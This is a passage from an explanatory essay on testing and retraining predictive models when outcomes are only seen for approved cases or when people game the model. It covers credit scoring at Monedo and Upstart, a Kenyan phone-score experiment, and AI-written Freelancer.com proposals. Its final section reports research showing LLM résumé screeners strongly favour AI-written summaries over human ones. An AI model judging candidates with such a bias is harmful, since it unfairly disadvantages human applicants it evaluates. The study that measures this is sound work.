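$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} M(f, H_j).$$

Suppose a new model would approve 50 people, of whom the old model approved 35 and refused 15. Three of the 35 defaulted. A test that ignores the refused applicants gives a default rate of 3 in 35, about 9%. If the test assigns the 15 a prior default risk of 40%, six of them default in an average draw, and the estimate rises to 9 in 50, or 18%. If their true risk is 60%, the correct figure is 12 in 50, or 24%. The method corrects most of the error, but extra draws would not remove the rest because it comes from the prior.

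Kozodoi and colleagues checked the estimates against the random sample. They report each error as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error across repeated trials.

| Measure | Error when ignoring refused applicants | Error with Bayesian evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | .1234 | .0111 |
| Average squared error of predictions | .0306 | .0073 |
| Bad rate among the safest 20–40% | .0356 | .0130 |

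An AUC error of .1234 is large. If a model's true AUC were 0.80, the estimate would be around 0.68 or 0.92, and we can't tell which from the error alone because squaring removes the sign. Another common correction, which gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble typical applicants, did not make the AUC estimate any more accurate (.1277). Weighting can't add data on the kinds of applicant that the old model never approved.

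The method's weak point is the prior, which usually comes from a model trained on approved borrowers. Such a model tends to underestimate the risk of lending to everybody else. Even when Kozodoi and colleagues severely degraded the priors in the simulation, the method still beat ignoring refused applicants. But its typical error in the bad rate was still about nine points, down from 20. It was also less accurate when the lender had overridden the model for reasons missing from the records. The method therefore suits Monedo, whose approvals were fully automated, better than a bank whose staff often overrule the score.

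Better testing raised estimated profit more than better training did. The researchers' version of reject inference discards the refused applicants who are most and least like approved ones, labels only those a simple model can classify with confidence, and retrains the scoring model. On Monedo's data, it lowered the bad rate among the safest applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. In a calculation with assumed loan terms, this training method raised profit by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent, while using Bayesian evaluation to choose the approval rate raised it by up to 5.7 cents.

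Random approvals avoid the need for a prior, but they cost money. The profit calculation assumed an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and, in its central case, a loss of half the amount due on a bad loan. On those terms, a good loan earns about $65 and a bad one loses about $155. At a 66% bad rate, each random loan would lose about $80 on average, and 1,967 of them would lose about $158,000. Monedo's actual terms may have been different, and larger loans could lose many times more. Random approvals also harm borrowers. About two-thirds of the people in Monedo's sample ended up at least three months behind, and most of those were probably people the lender would normally have refused.

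### Retraining on approved borrowers

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that when a lender keeps retraining its model on approved borrowers' repayments, the model can become steadily more confident in a mistake instead of correcting it.

Their example has two kinds of applicant, and all of them would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1 and one in ten has x = 1. The model's score is θx, where the single parameter θ lies between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender approves anyone whose score is at least 0. When θ is positive, it approves only the applicants with x = 1. The lender sees repayment only from the people it approves, and they all repay, so retraining pushes θ up to B. If the lender could also see whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, retraining would bring θ down to 0, where it would approve everyone.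 Because B can be any size, the two values of θ can be arbitrarily far apart.

The lender in this example turns away 90% of applicants, all of them good risks, yet its records show no mistakes by the model. This happens even though the applicants never change in response to the model. The example is artificial, since a real credit model would have more than one parameter and could at least learn that most people repay. But real lenders also can't observe whether the people they reject would have repaid, so their records don't show which rejections were mistakes.

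Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses a range for each refused applicant where Bayesian evaluation uses a single prior. Write α(x) for the probability that someone with features x repays, and assume that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two people's features. An approved applicant x′ then limits what is possible for a refused applicant x:

$$\alpha(x') - L\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x') + L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

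If L is 0.15 and an approved person two units away has a 60% chance of repaying, the refused person's chance lies between 30% and 90%. Comparisons with other approved applicants may narrow that range. The lender then retrains the model using real outcomes for approved applicants and, for refused ones, a loss at least as bad as the worst case within the range.

The target is the *stable* model, the one that retraining with full information would leave unchanged. Suppose that each round of full-information retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most a fraction η of what it was, with η below 1. If the worst-case method never differs from full-information retraining by more than κ in one round, it eventually stays within

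$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}$$

of the stable model. Narrower ranges make κ smaller. In a lending simulation based on the 2003 credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average range narrowed to about eight percentage points. The method came closer to the stable model than any of its rivals, including retraining on approved borrowers alone.

The correction depends on L, which a lender cannot work out from its approved borrowers if it approves everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it. The main simulations assumed that the lender knew L. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. A few random approvals could therefore support a correction for many refused applicants, at much lower cost than testing on random approvals alone.

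### Whom Upstart's model turned away

Upstart (2020) described its model to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, as "trained by every loan underwritten through the Platform". The model therefore gets no training data from applicants who are refused or who turn down an offer.

Upstart uses machine learning and data that include borrowers' education to decide whether people get loans from its partner banks and investors, and at what interest rate. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, a 2020 study by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, found that an example borrower with a degree from the historically Black Howard University would pay more for a loan than one with a degree from New York University. Upstart disputed the study, but in December 2020 it signed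 an agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), that made the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax its independent monitor. The firm was to look for adverse effects on legally protected groups and for less discriminatory models that were still predictive.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, ran two tests. The first looked for *close proxies*, inputs that are predictive solely or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic such as race. The firm examined the inputs one at a time and found no evidence that any acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, according to its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). A machine-learning model can also predict race from a combination of harmless-looking inputs, which the firm says its method could not detect.

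The second test compared approval rates and interest rates between groups. For approvals, the monitor calculated the *adverse impact ratio* by dividing a protected group's approval rate by a comparison group's. It compared Black applicants, for example, with non-Hispanic white applicants. If the rates were 40% and 50%, the ratio would be 0.80. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation across everyone. A statistically significant disparity warranted further investigation if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 or the interest-rate figure was above 0.30.

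The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), gives approval-rate ratios for Black applicants below the 0.90 threshold in early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. Women had lower approval rates than men in early 2021 and early 2022, and Hispanic applicants had lower rates than white applicants in early 2022, but these ratios stayed above the threshold. The public report withholds many exact figures as commercially sensitive. The monitor found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below the 0.30 threshold. Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) describes this as finding no pricing disparities.

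The monitor, Relman Colfax, deliberately did not adjust these ratios for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate measure of risk may have an equally good substitute that excludes fewer Black applicants. It says that the disparities "do not, standing alone, demonstrate a fair lending violation", and that it often finds such disparities in other credit models. Under US law, the next questions are whether the model serves a legitimate business need and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve it.

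A model can approve groups at different rates even if it uses no close proxies for group membership, because income, debts and credit history can all predict repayment and also differ on average between groups. Upstart had no repayment records for the people its model refused, so the approval gap can't show whether the model was wrong about them.

### The dispute over a slightly less accurate model

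The monitor searched for alternative models by removing combinations of inputs and adjusting training settings, and found two that stood out. It judged accuracy by Upstart's own confidential score, which combines errors in predicting default and early repayment, so lower scores are better.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
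| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The firm instead recommended a rule for future updates, but the two sides never agreed on it.

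Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much less accurate an alternative model could be. The monitor based its limit on the uncertainty in the existing model's score. Upstart divides its data into parts, or *folds*, and tests the model on each in turn. With five folds, the average score had a standard error of 10 points, so another set of similar data would probably give an average within 10 points of the first. The monitor would accept any alternative whose average fell within that range. It argued that Upstart, by launching its model, had already accepted that performance might turn out that much worse.

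Upstart compares the two models on each fold and tests whether the difference is reliably above zero. Suppose lower scores are better, the existing model scores 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five folds, and an alternative scores 5 points worse on each. The existing model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average of 505 is inside the monitor's range, so the monitor would accept it, but Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every fold.

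Upstart's comparison is better for finding out which model is more accurate on the available data. Some folds are harder than others for both models, and comparing the models fold by fold removes that noise. But a difference can be certain and still too small to matter. The monitor was asking whether the difference matters, and its range is an imperfect way to judge that because the width depends partly on how the testing is done. With the 15 folds that Upstart normally uses, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, which the monitor thought too narrow, and Model 2, at 4.8, would only just pass. A limit based on the cost of the lost accuracy would be easier to defend.

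Upstart told the monitor that it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, and that the proposed rule would compromise its models unacceptably. The 3.6% fall in expected profit gives that argument some support. But the estimate treats the existing model's predictions as true and leaves out refused applicants who would have repaid. Relman Colfax thinks a company that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, because it built its existing model to be as accurate as possible. Upstart says its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Relman Colfax also accepts that a court might side with Upstart.

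One experiment suggests that small differences in test scores may not last. Relman Colfax trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018, one of them designed to reduce disparities. On held-out loans from the same period, the fairer model's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of the data. The result favours the monitor, but the monitor had used records up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, so the fairer model benefited from some information about the later loans. The test was also limited to loans that had passed Upstart's earlier screening.

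By the end, Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It planned to use its newest search method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost of running it.

### Loan losses from 2020 to 2022 and the tightening of 2025

The monitor studied approvals, but investors mostly care about losses. Relman Colfax compared predictions with repayments for loans made in 2017 and early 2018 and found that Upstart's model had predicted too many defaults. Loans from 2020 also tended to do better than forecast, when government stimulus payments were helping people keep up with their debts. But many loans from 2021 and the first half of 2022 did worse than forecast. Upstart mainly blamed the economy, including the end of the stimulus. It had also expanded its lending very quickly in 2021, so its borrowers may have changed.

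A forecast made borrower by borrower already allows for some changes in who borrows. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a lender's borrowers in 2020 are in a safe grade with a 4% default risk and 30% are in a risky grade with a 12% risk. The forecast default rate is 6.4%. By 2022 the two grades are equal in size, so the forecast rises to 8%. If 6% of the safe grade and 18% of the risky grade then default, the actual rate is 12%. The model predicted the 1.6-point increase that came from the change in the mix of grades. The other 4 points are the model's error. They could come from outside drift, or from changes in the pool of borrowers that the grades do not capture, such as people in the same grade having more debts elsewhere.

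Older loans can help separate the two explanations. Upstart's loans run for three or five years, so many borrowers from 2020 were still repaying in 2022. If the end of stimulus caused the extra defaults, defaults should have risen in the same months among old and new borrowers, and among similar customers of other lenders. If the new borrowers were the cause, defaults on the older loans should not have risen. Total losses by loan year are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The CFPB had asked Upstart to report changes in both its customer population and its model's performance, which are the right things to track.

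The two causes can also combine, because a lender that retrains its model carries the effects of a recession or recovery into later loans. For example, someone who repaid in 2020 with the help of a stimulus payment enters the training data as a good risk. A model trained on many such borrowers will underestimate the risk of similar applicants once the payments stop, and will approve more of them.

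In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's model may have erred in the opposite direction. It responded to signs of a weakening economy by approving fewer applicants and raising interest rates somewhat, which lost the company business. It is hard to judge from the repayment records whether this was prudent. Losses on the remaining loans could be low whether the model had avoided real danger or had turned away good customers for no reason. To tell the difference, Upstart would have needed to approve a random sample of the applicants its model had begun to refuse.

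## A phone-based credit score in Kenya whose users learned the rule

A lender that approves some applicants at random learns how the people it would otherwise refuse repay, but not how applicants will behave once they learn what raises their score. Such changes in behavior are a particular risk for "digital credit", small loans that people apply for through a phone app. The app records how the applicant uses the phone, and a model turns the record into a credit score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. It also mentions a fraudster who spent months working out one lender's rule with 30 SIM cards and then took $30,000 in a day.

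### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these products and, with the Busara Center in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead, eventually up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) a week.

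In some weeks participants received a fixed sum regardless of what they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. A few offers deducted money for each action. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments.

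They expressed each response as a cost. The cheaper a behaviour is to change, the more of it a small payment buys.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week for each extra US cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

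Calls were harder to change than texts, and incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones because they require somebody else's help. The individual figures are rough. A simpler analysis found that people sent about 25 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. But the evidence that payments changed behaviour overall was strong. People in the top tenth for gaming ability found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth.

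### A rule that allows for the response

A linear rule pays a person, or sets a credit limit, by adding up weighted behaviours:

$$s(x) = a + \sum_k w_k x_k,$$

where x_k is the amount of behaviour k, w_k is its weight and a is a base amount. Let n_ik be the amount of behaviour k that person i would choose without any incentive. Björkegren and colleagues assume that moving away from it has a quadratic cost,

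$$\frac{c_k}{2g_i}\,(x_{ik}-n_{ik})^2,$$

where c_k is the cost of changing the behaviour and g_i is the person's gaming ability. One more unit of the behaviour earns w_k and costs an additional c_k(x_ik − n_ik)/g_i. The person stops when the two are equal, which gives

$$x_{ik}^{*} = n_{ik} + \frac{g_i\,w_k}{c_k}.$$

So doubling a weight doubles the shift in behaviour. The experiment's results roughly matched this, though people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards.

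Ordinary training chooses the weights that best fit natural behaviour. The adapted method, which the researchers call *strategy-robust*, chooses the weights that best fit behaviour after the shift. If y_i is the right payment for person i, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y_i - a - \sum_k w_k\Big(n_{ik}+\frac{g_i w_k}{c_k}\Big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The weights appear twice, as the parameters do in performative risk. In effect, the lender has estimated its own distribution map.

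An invented example shows what this does to a rule. Suppose the right credit limit is $100, plus $3 for every text a customer naturally sends above the average, plus $2 for every call they receive above the average. Each customer naturally sends either 10 more or 10 fewer texts than average and, independently, receives either 10 more or 10 fewer calls. Half the customers can send extra texts, and sending n extra texts costs them $0.025 × n². The other half never change their texting, and nobody can change how many calls they receive. Whether a customer can send extra texts is unrelated to their right limit, and customers value each extra dollar of credit at a dollar.

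| Rule | Weight on texts | Extra texts from each gamer | Typical error after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3 | 60 | $127 |
| Texts left out | $0 | 0 | $30 |
| Adapted | $1 | 20 | $22 |

The typical error is the root mean square. The standard rule fits the old data perfectly, but then gives each person who games it $180 too much. Leaving out texts stops the gaming but discards useful information. The adapted rule keeps the $2 weight on calls, cuts the weight on texts to $1 and lowers the base amount to $90. Its errors are $20 from underweighting texts and $10 from gaming, which combine to about $22.

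If all customers sent the same 60 extra texts, the lender could keep the standard weights and subtract $180 from everybody. The lasting damage comes from differences in how much people game, because the lender can't tell a gamer from someone who naturally texts a lot. This was also true in Kenya. When Björkegren and colleagues removed unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules by error no better than a model that assumed nobody responded to the rules.

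Gaming the score can even help a lender if the applicants it wants to approve are the ones who find gaming easiest. The adapted method then puts *more* weight on the behaviour those applicants change.

### What happened when users saw the rule

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app paid people according to complete rules. It offered a participant, for instance, up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from her phone use that she had a high income. Some participants saw only the offer. Others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn.

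People were poor at guessing the formula. Average behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 75.4% when they could.

For income, the standard rule deducted about 0.40 shillings for each text sent and added 0.63 for each call made. The adapted rule deducted only 0.11 for each text sent, plus a further 0.12 for texts sent or received in the evening, but still added 0.54 for each call. Across income, intelligence, marital status and the other traits the researchers tried to predict, the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid was as follows.

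| | Standard rule | Adapted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test on natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A developer who relied on the ordinary test would have chosen the standard rule, but disclosing the formula raised that rule's error by 23%. Switching to the adapted rule at disclosure would have kept the error to 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the study, put this figure at about 8%. The adapted rule's error was 11% higher when disclosed than when kept secret.

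When the rules were disclosed, the adapted rule's advantage was statistically significant across all the traits together, but not for income alone. The advantage may also be larger than a typical developer would see, because the researchers favoured traits for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix).

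None of the rules was very accurate even before people gamed them. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so a rule based on it would have a typical error only about 1.5% lower than a rule that paid everybody the same amount. With so small an advantage, a little gaming can make the phone-based rule the less accurate of the two. Real credit scores may start out more accurate, so gaming could reduce their accuracy by more.

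Cash rewards also differ from loans. The average payout was close to a typical digital loan of about $5, but a borrower has to repay the loan, which makes gaming less attractive. That doesn't deter a fraudster who never intends to repay, and an honest borrower may still game the score to work towards much larger loans. The payments also couldn't change anyone's income or intelligence, whereas a loan can affect whether the borrower repays. Participants also had a calculator, which few lenders would give applicants. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary phone users will game a rule they understand, but the 23% is a poor estimate of how much a lender would lose.

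### Why retraining may not be enough

If the lender keeps the rule secret and retrains the model whenever people work it out, the weight on texting in the invented example never settles on one value. The first retraining seems to work. It cuts the weight to $0.30, because the gamers' 60 extra texts have made texting a poor guide to the right limit. But at $0.30 gamers send just 6 extra texts, so texting becomes informative again and the next retraining raises the weight to $2.75. The next three weights are $0.35, $2.67 and $0.37, and they get closer to alternating permanently between $2.62 and $0.38.

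Every second model in this cycle looks excellent before launch, with a typical error of $11 on the latest data, but its error rises to $90 in use. The latest data come from a period when users gained little by gaming the score. The other models have errors of about $28 both before and after launch. Retraining would leave a weight of about $1.21 unchanged, with an error of $23, but it never reaches that weight.

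Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining using the behaviour they had measured in Kenya, but did not try it in the field. After about four rounds, the retrained rules were nearly as good as the adapted rule. The rule for income then got slightly worse, and the rule for intelligence declined more seriously, ending up less accurate than before any retraining. Training on data from all past rounds can reduce these swings, but in another of the study's simulations this took several rounds and still did worse than the adapted method.

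Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining is certain to settle down. It does so if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly the distribution of cases responds to the model. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε. This movement is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance cases must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the invented example, raising the weight on texts by $1 makes half the customers send 20 more texts and the rest none, so cases move by 10 texts on average.

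The other two symbols describe the loss. *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least that the loss curves upwards around its best parameters. If the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the data can move its lowest point a long way. *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when a case changes by one unit. Retraining therefore overcorrects when people respond strongly (high ε), when the loss is flat (low γ) or when its slope depends heavily on individual cases (high β).

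Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. If it is 1 or more, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge. In the texting example, a weight 10 cents above the stable value leads to one about 11 cents below it in the next round, so the swings grow until they reach the permanent cycle.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. It predicts best given the behaviour it causes, but a different model might cause behaviour that is easier to predict. That is why the adapted weight of $1 slightly outperforms the stable $1.21. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the distribution changes too abruptly.

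Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the guarantee to allow for outside drift. In round t, they write the distribution as

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and α_t is its share of the mixture. Retraining then has a guarantee if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\beta},$$

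where α_min is the smallest share in any round. If at least half the data always come from the unaffected part, people in the other half can respond twice as strongly before the guarantee fails.

Drift therefore makes retraining less likely to overreact, but it also moves the stable model. Suppose each retraining at least halves the distance to the current stable model, which then moves by up to Δ before the next round. The lender's model will eventually stay within 2Δ of the stable model, but may never reach it. Lee and Zrnic show more generally that the total extra loss, compared with using the stable model in every round, has an upper bound that grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining works well if the economy changes slowly, but much less well if it often changes sharply.

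The length of each round also matters. A lender whose loans last a few weeks can retrain its model often, but one making three-year loans may learn that people have gamed its model only after it has approved thousands more applicants who did so.

### Measuring the response before launch

A lender could estimate ε before launch by running a small pilot, offering recruited participants random payments for changing the behaviours it plans to score. It would learn roughly which behaviours are easy to change and how much people differ in changing them, and could choose the weights accordingly.

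In Kenya, the researchers used payments for single behaviours to predict correctly which method would do better under disclosure, but they greatly overestimated the gap. They predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule and $4.02 for the adapted rule, and the actual errors were $4.64 and $4.13. After the payments, they were also still unsure how much to allow for differences in gaming ability, so they chose a value using simulations and checked it when people were responding to complete rules. A pilot should therefore also show the complete rule to a random group of participants and compare their scores with those of people who haven't seen it.

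The Kenyan experiment spent 19 weeks on enrolment and payments for single behaviours before the complete rules began. A lender could save money by testing only the behaviours its model is likely to use, and the measurements may not need to be precise. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements. Even so, in a simulation, a rule for income based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement gained by using the measurements. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

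A pilot measures how hard or expensive it is to change a behaviour when the pilot runs. The change can become cheaper later if phone companies cut the price of calls, or easier if a new tool does the work, as AI has done for written job applications. A lender would then need to repeat the pilot, even if its own model had not changed.

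## Job applications on Freelancer.com after applicants gained AI writing tools

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace for short digital jobs, such as building a website. To apply, a worker submits a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. Before late 2022, a proposal that dealt with the details of the job was a useful sign that its writer would do the work well. Then language models let applicants write such proposals with almost no effort. Unlike the phone users in Kenya, applicants didn't need to learn a scoring formula, because everybody knew that employers had always liked tailored proposals.

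### Why a tailored proposal carried information

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, build on an idea that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. A signal can reveal ability if sending it costs able people less than it costs others. Suppose a worker has probability p₀ of getting a job with a generic proposal and p₁ with a tailored one, would gain v from the job, and pays a cost c in time and effort to tailor. Tailoring is worthwhile if

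$$(p_1 - p_0)\,v > c.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that tailoring a proposal to build a website raises a programmer's chance of a $50 gain from 1% to 4%, which makes tailoring worth $1.50. An able programmer understands the job quickly and writes a specific reply in two minutes, which costs her $1 worth of time. A weaker one needs five minutes, which would cost him $2.50, so he pastes in his usual text. Employers can then tell the two apart, even though the proposal does nothing to improve the finished website. If a writing tool cuts the cost to five cents for both, both send tailored proposals.

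AI writing tools could make a screening model fail even if it had passed a well-designed test. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and 80% of the able ones tailor their proposals, compared with 20% of the rest. If a model picks tailored proposals, 80% of its picks are able workers in both the training data and the held-out data. Once the tools lead 90% of both groups to tailor their proposals, only half of its picks are able, which is no better than choosing at random.

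Galdin and Silbert studied human employers rather than a screening model, but they faced the same problem when deciding how to measure tailoring. They rejected training a model on successful applications from before ChatGPT, because the features that predicted success depended on how the market worked at the time.

### What happened to the signal

The data cover about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them. A language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compared each proposal with the job post and scored it 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five criteria measured tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and counted double. The other four measured general qualities such as clear English. A proposal scored zero for tailoring if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. Total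 scores ranged from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

The platform's click records also showed how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. A given worker usually wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, so the score reflected effort.

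| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in the bid with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detected |

The $26 is large for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. It comes from a statistical comparison of applications that employers probably looked at, adjusted for the bid, the worker's reputation and country, and how early the worker found the job.

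The last row matters most for a screening model. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher was about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 this relationship had disappeared. The later sample is smaller (1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185), but it is large enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. Selective labels can't easily explain the change either. An employer who hires someone despite a poor proposal has probably seen some other merit, which makes proposals look less informative than they are, but this bias should have shrunk as employers paid less attention to proposals.

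Effort still predicted good work almost as well in 2024 as before, but employers could no longer infer effort from the text of a proposal. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Scores were also more spread out than before, so the proposals had not all come to look alike.

The timing suggests that the writing tools raised scores and weakened their effect on hiring. A given worker's average score was stable until Freelancer.com launched its tool in April 2023, then rose sharply. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised the chance of getting hired by 30–40%. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the platform launched its own tool.

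### A simulated market without the signal

These observations don't show how many able workers lost jobs to weaker ones. Ability is not directly visible, and other things changed too. The number of applications per job more than doubled, for instance, and language models may have made coders more productive. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, in four steps:

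1. They estimated from past hiring how a worker's chance of getting a job depended on the bid and on the effort put into the proposal.
2. They assumed that each worker had chosen the best bid and effort given those chances, and worked backwards to the worker's ability and cost of doing the job.
3. They calculated what employers could infer about ability from a proposal and a bid, and how much employers would pay for it.
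4. They removed the proposals, let workers compete on price alone, and recalculated who got hired.

In this simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than before, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers can't make up for the lost signal by bidding lower, because their costs tend to be slightly higher. Employers can't rely on other visible information, such as reputation and country, because it explains only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

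The 19% and 14% figures apply to a complete loss of the signal, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The figures also depend on step 2, which treats ability as whatever makes it easier for a worker to put effort into a proposal. That assumption is reasonable because hired workers who put in more effort got better ratings. But Galdin and Silbert did not observe real employers hiring weaker workers at these rates.

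### Why total hiring barely moved

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the same platform and found the same weakening of the signal, but no sign of harm to the market as a whole. They used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They could compare workers who had Freelancer.com's writing tool with workers who didn't, because the platform gave it only to those on certain paid plans. They measured tailoring by how much a proposal's distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post.

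Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who had previously tailored least gained the most from access to it. The link between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, fell by 52%. It fell by 36% even for proposals written without the platform's tool. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so workers who still wrote their own tailored proposals got less credit for them. Employers who had hired before reacted more strongly than those who hadn't.

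But the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project did not noticeably change, nor did bids or the prices employers paid. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers turned to other information, since the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger.

Both studies can be right, mainly because the number of hires can stay about the same while the mix of workers hired changes. Suppose employers fill 100 jobs, 60 with able workers, who complete 90% of their jobs, and 40 with weaker workers, who complete 80%. Together they complete 86 jobs. If the split becomes 50–50, able workers get a sixth fewer jobs, but the total completed falls only to 85. Similarly, in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the hiring rate drops by only 1.5% and employers end up about as well off as before, because lower wages make up for weaker workers.

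The studies also differ in how much of the signal is lost. The simulation removes it entirely, while Cui and colleagues observed the first five months of its decline after the tool's launch. They call their findings on the wider market preliminary, and the simulation's 5% fall in wages has no counterpart in their data. In Galdin and Silbert's own records, which cover a longer period, the average winning bid fell by nearly 5% after ChatGPT's release, but stiffer competition could have caused that.

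The two studies disagree about reputation. If it predicts ability as poorly as Galdin and Silbert estimate, employers who rely on it more are replacing a good signal with a poor one. The stable completion rates don't settle the question, because Cui and colleagues did not measure ability and better coding tools could have hidden a decline in the workers employers chose. Either way, relying on reputation favours established workers over newcomers, and many employers outside such platforms have no comparable record of past work.

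### Language models that prefer AI-written résumés

Many employers now use language models to read applications, which creates another problem when applicants use them too. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours résumés that it wrote itself. They took 2,245 real résumés from before the spread of language models, removed the opening summaries, and had each model write new ones, leaving the rest unchanged. The model then chose the stronger of the human summary and its own, shown in random order. Both summaries described the same person, so a preference could not reflect better qualifications.

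The models' preference for their own summaries could reflect better writing, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. An 82-point preference means choosing the model's own summary about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. Eighteen people also judged a smaller set of pairs, and the three models tested this way kept choosing their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better. The preference was generally weaker, but remained, when the models only polished existing summaries.

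"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this. When models chose between their own summaries and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points after the adjustment for quality, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. When human judgments were used to measure quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over other models'. There is much stronger evidence that these models favour AI writing over human writing than that an applicant must guess which model the employer uses.

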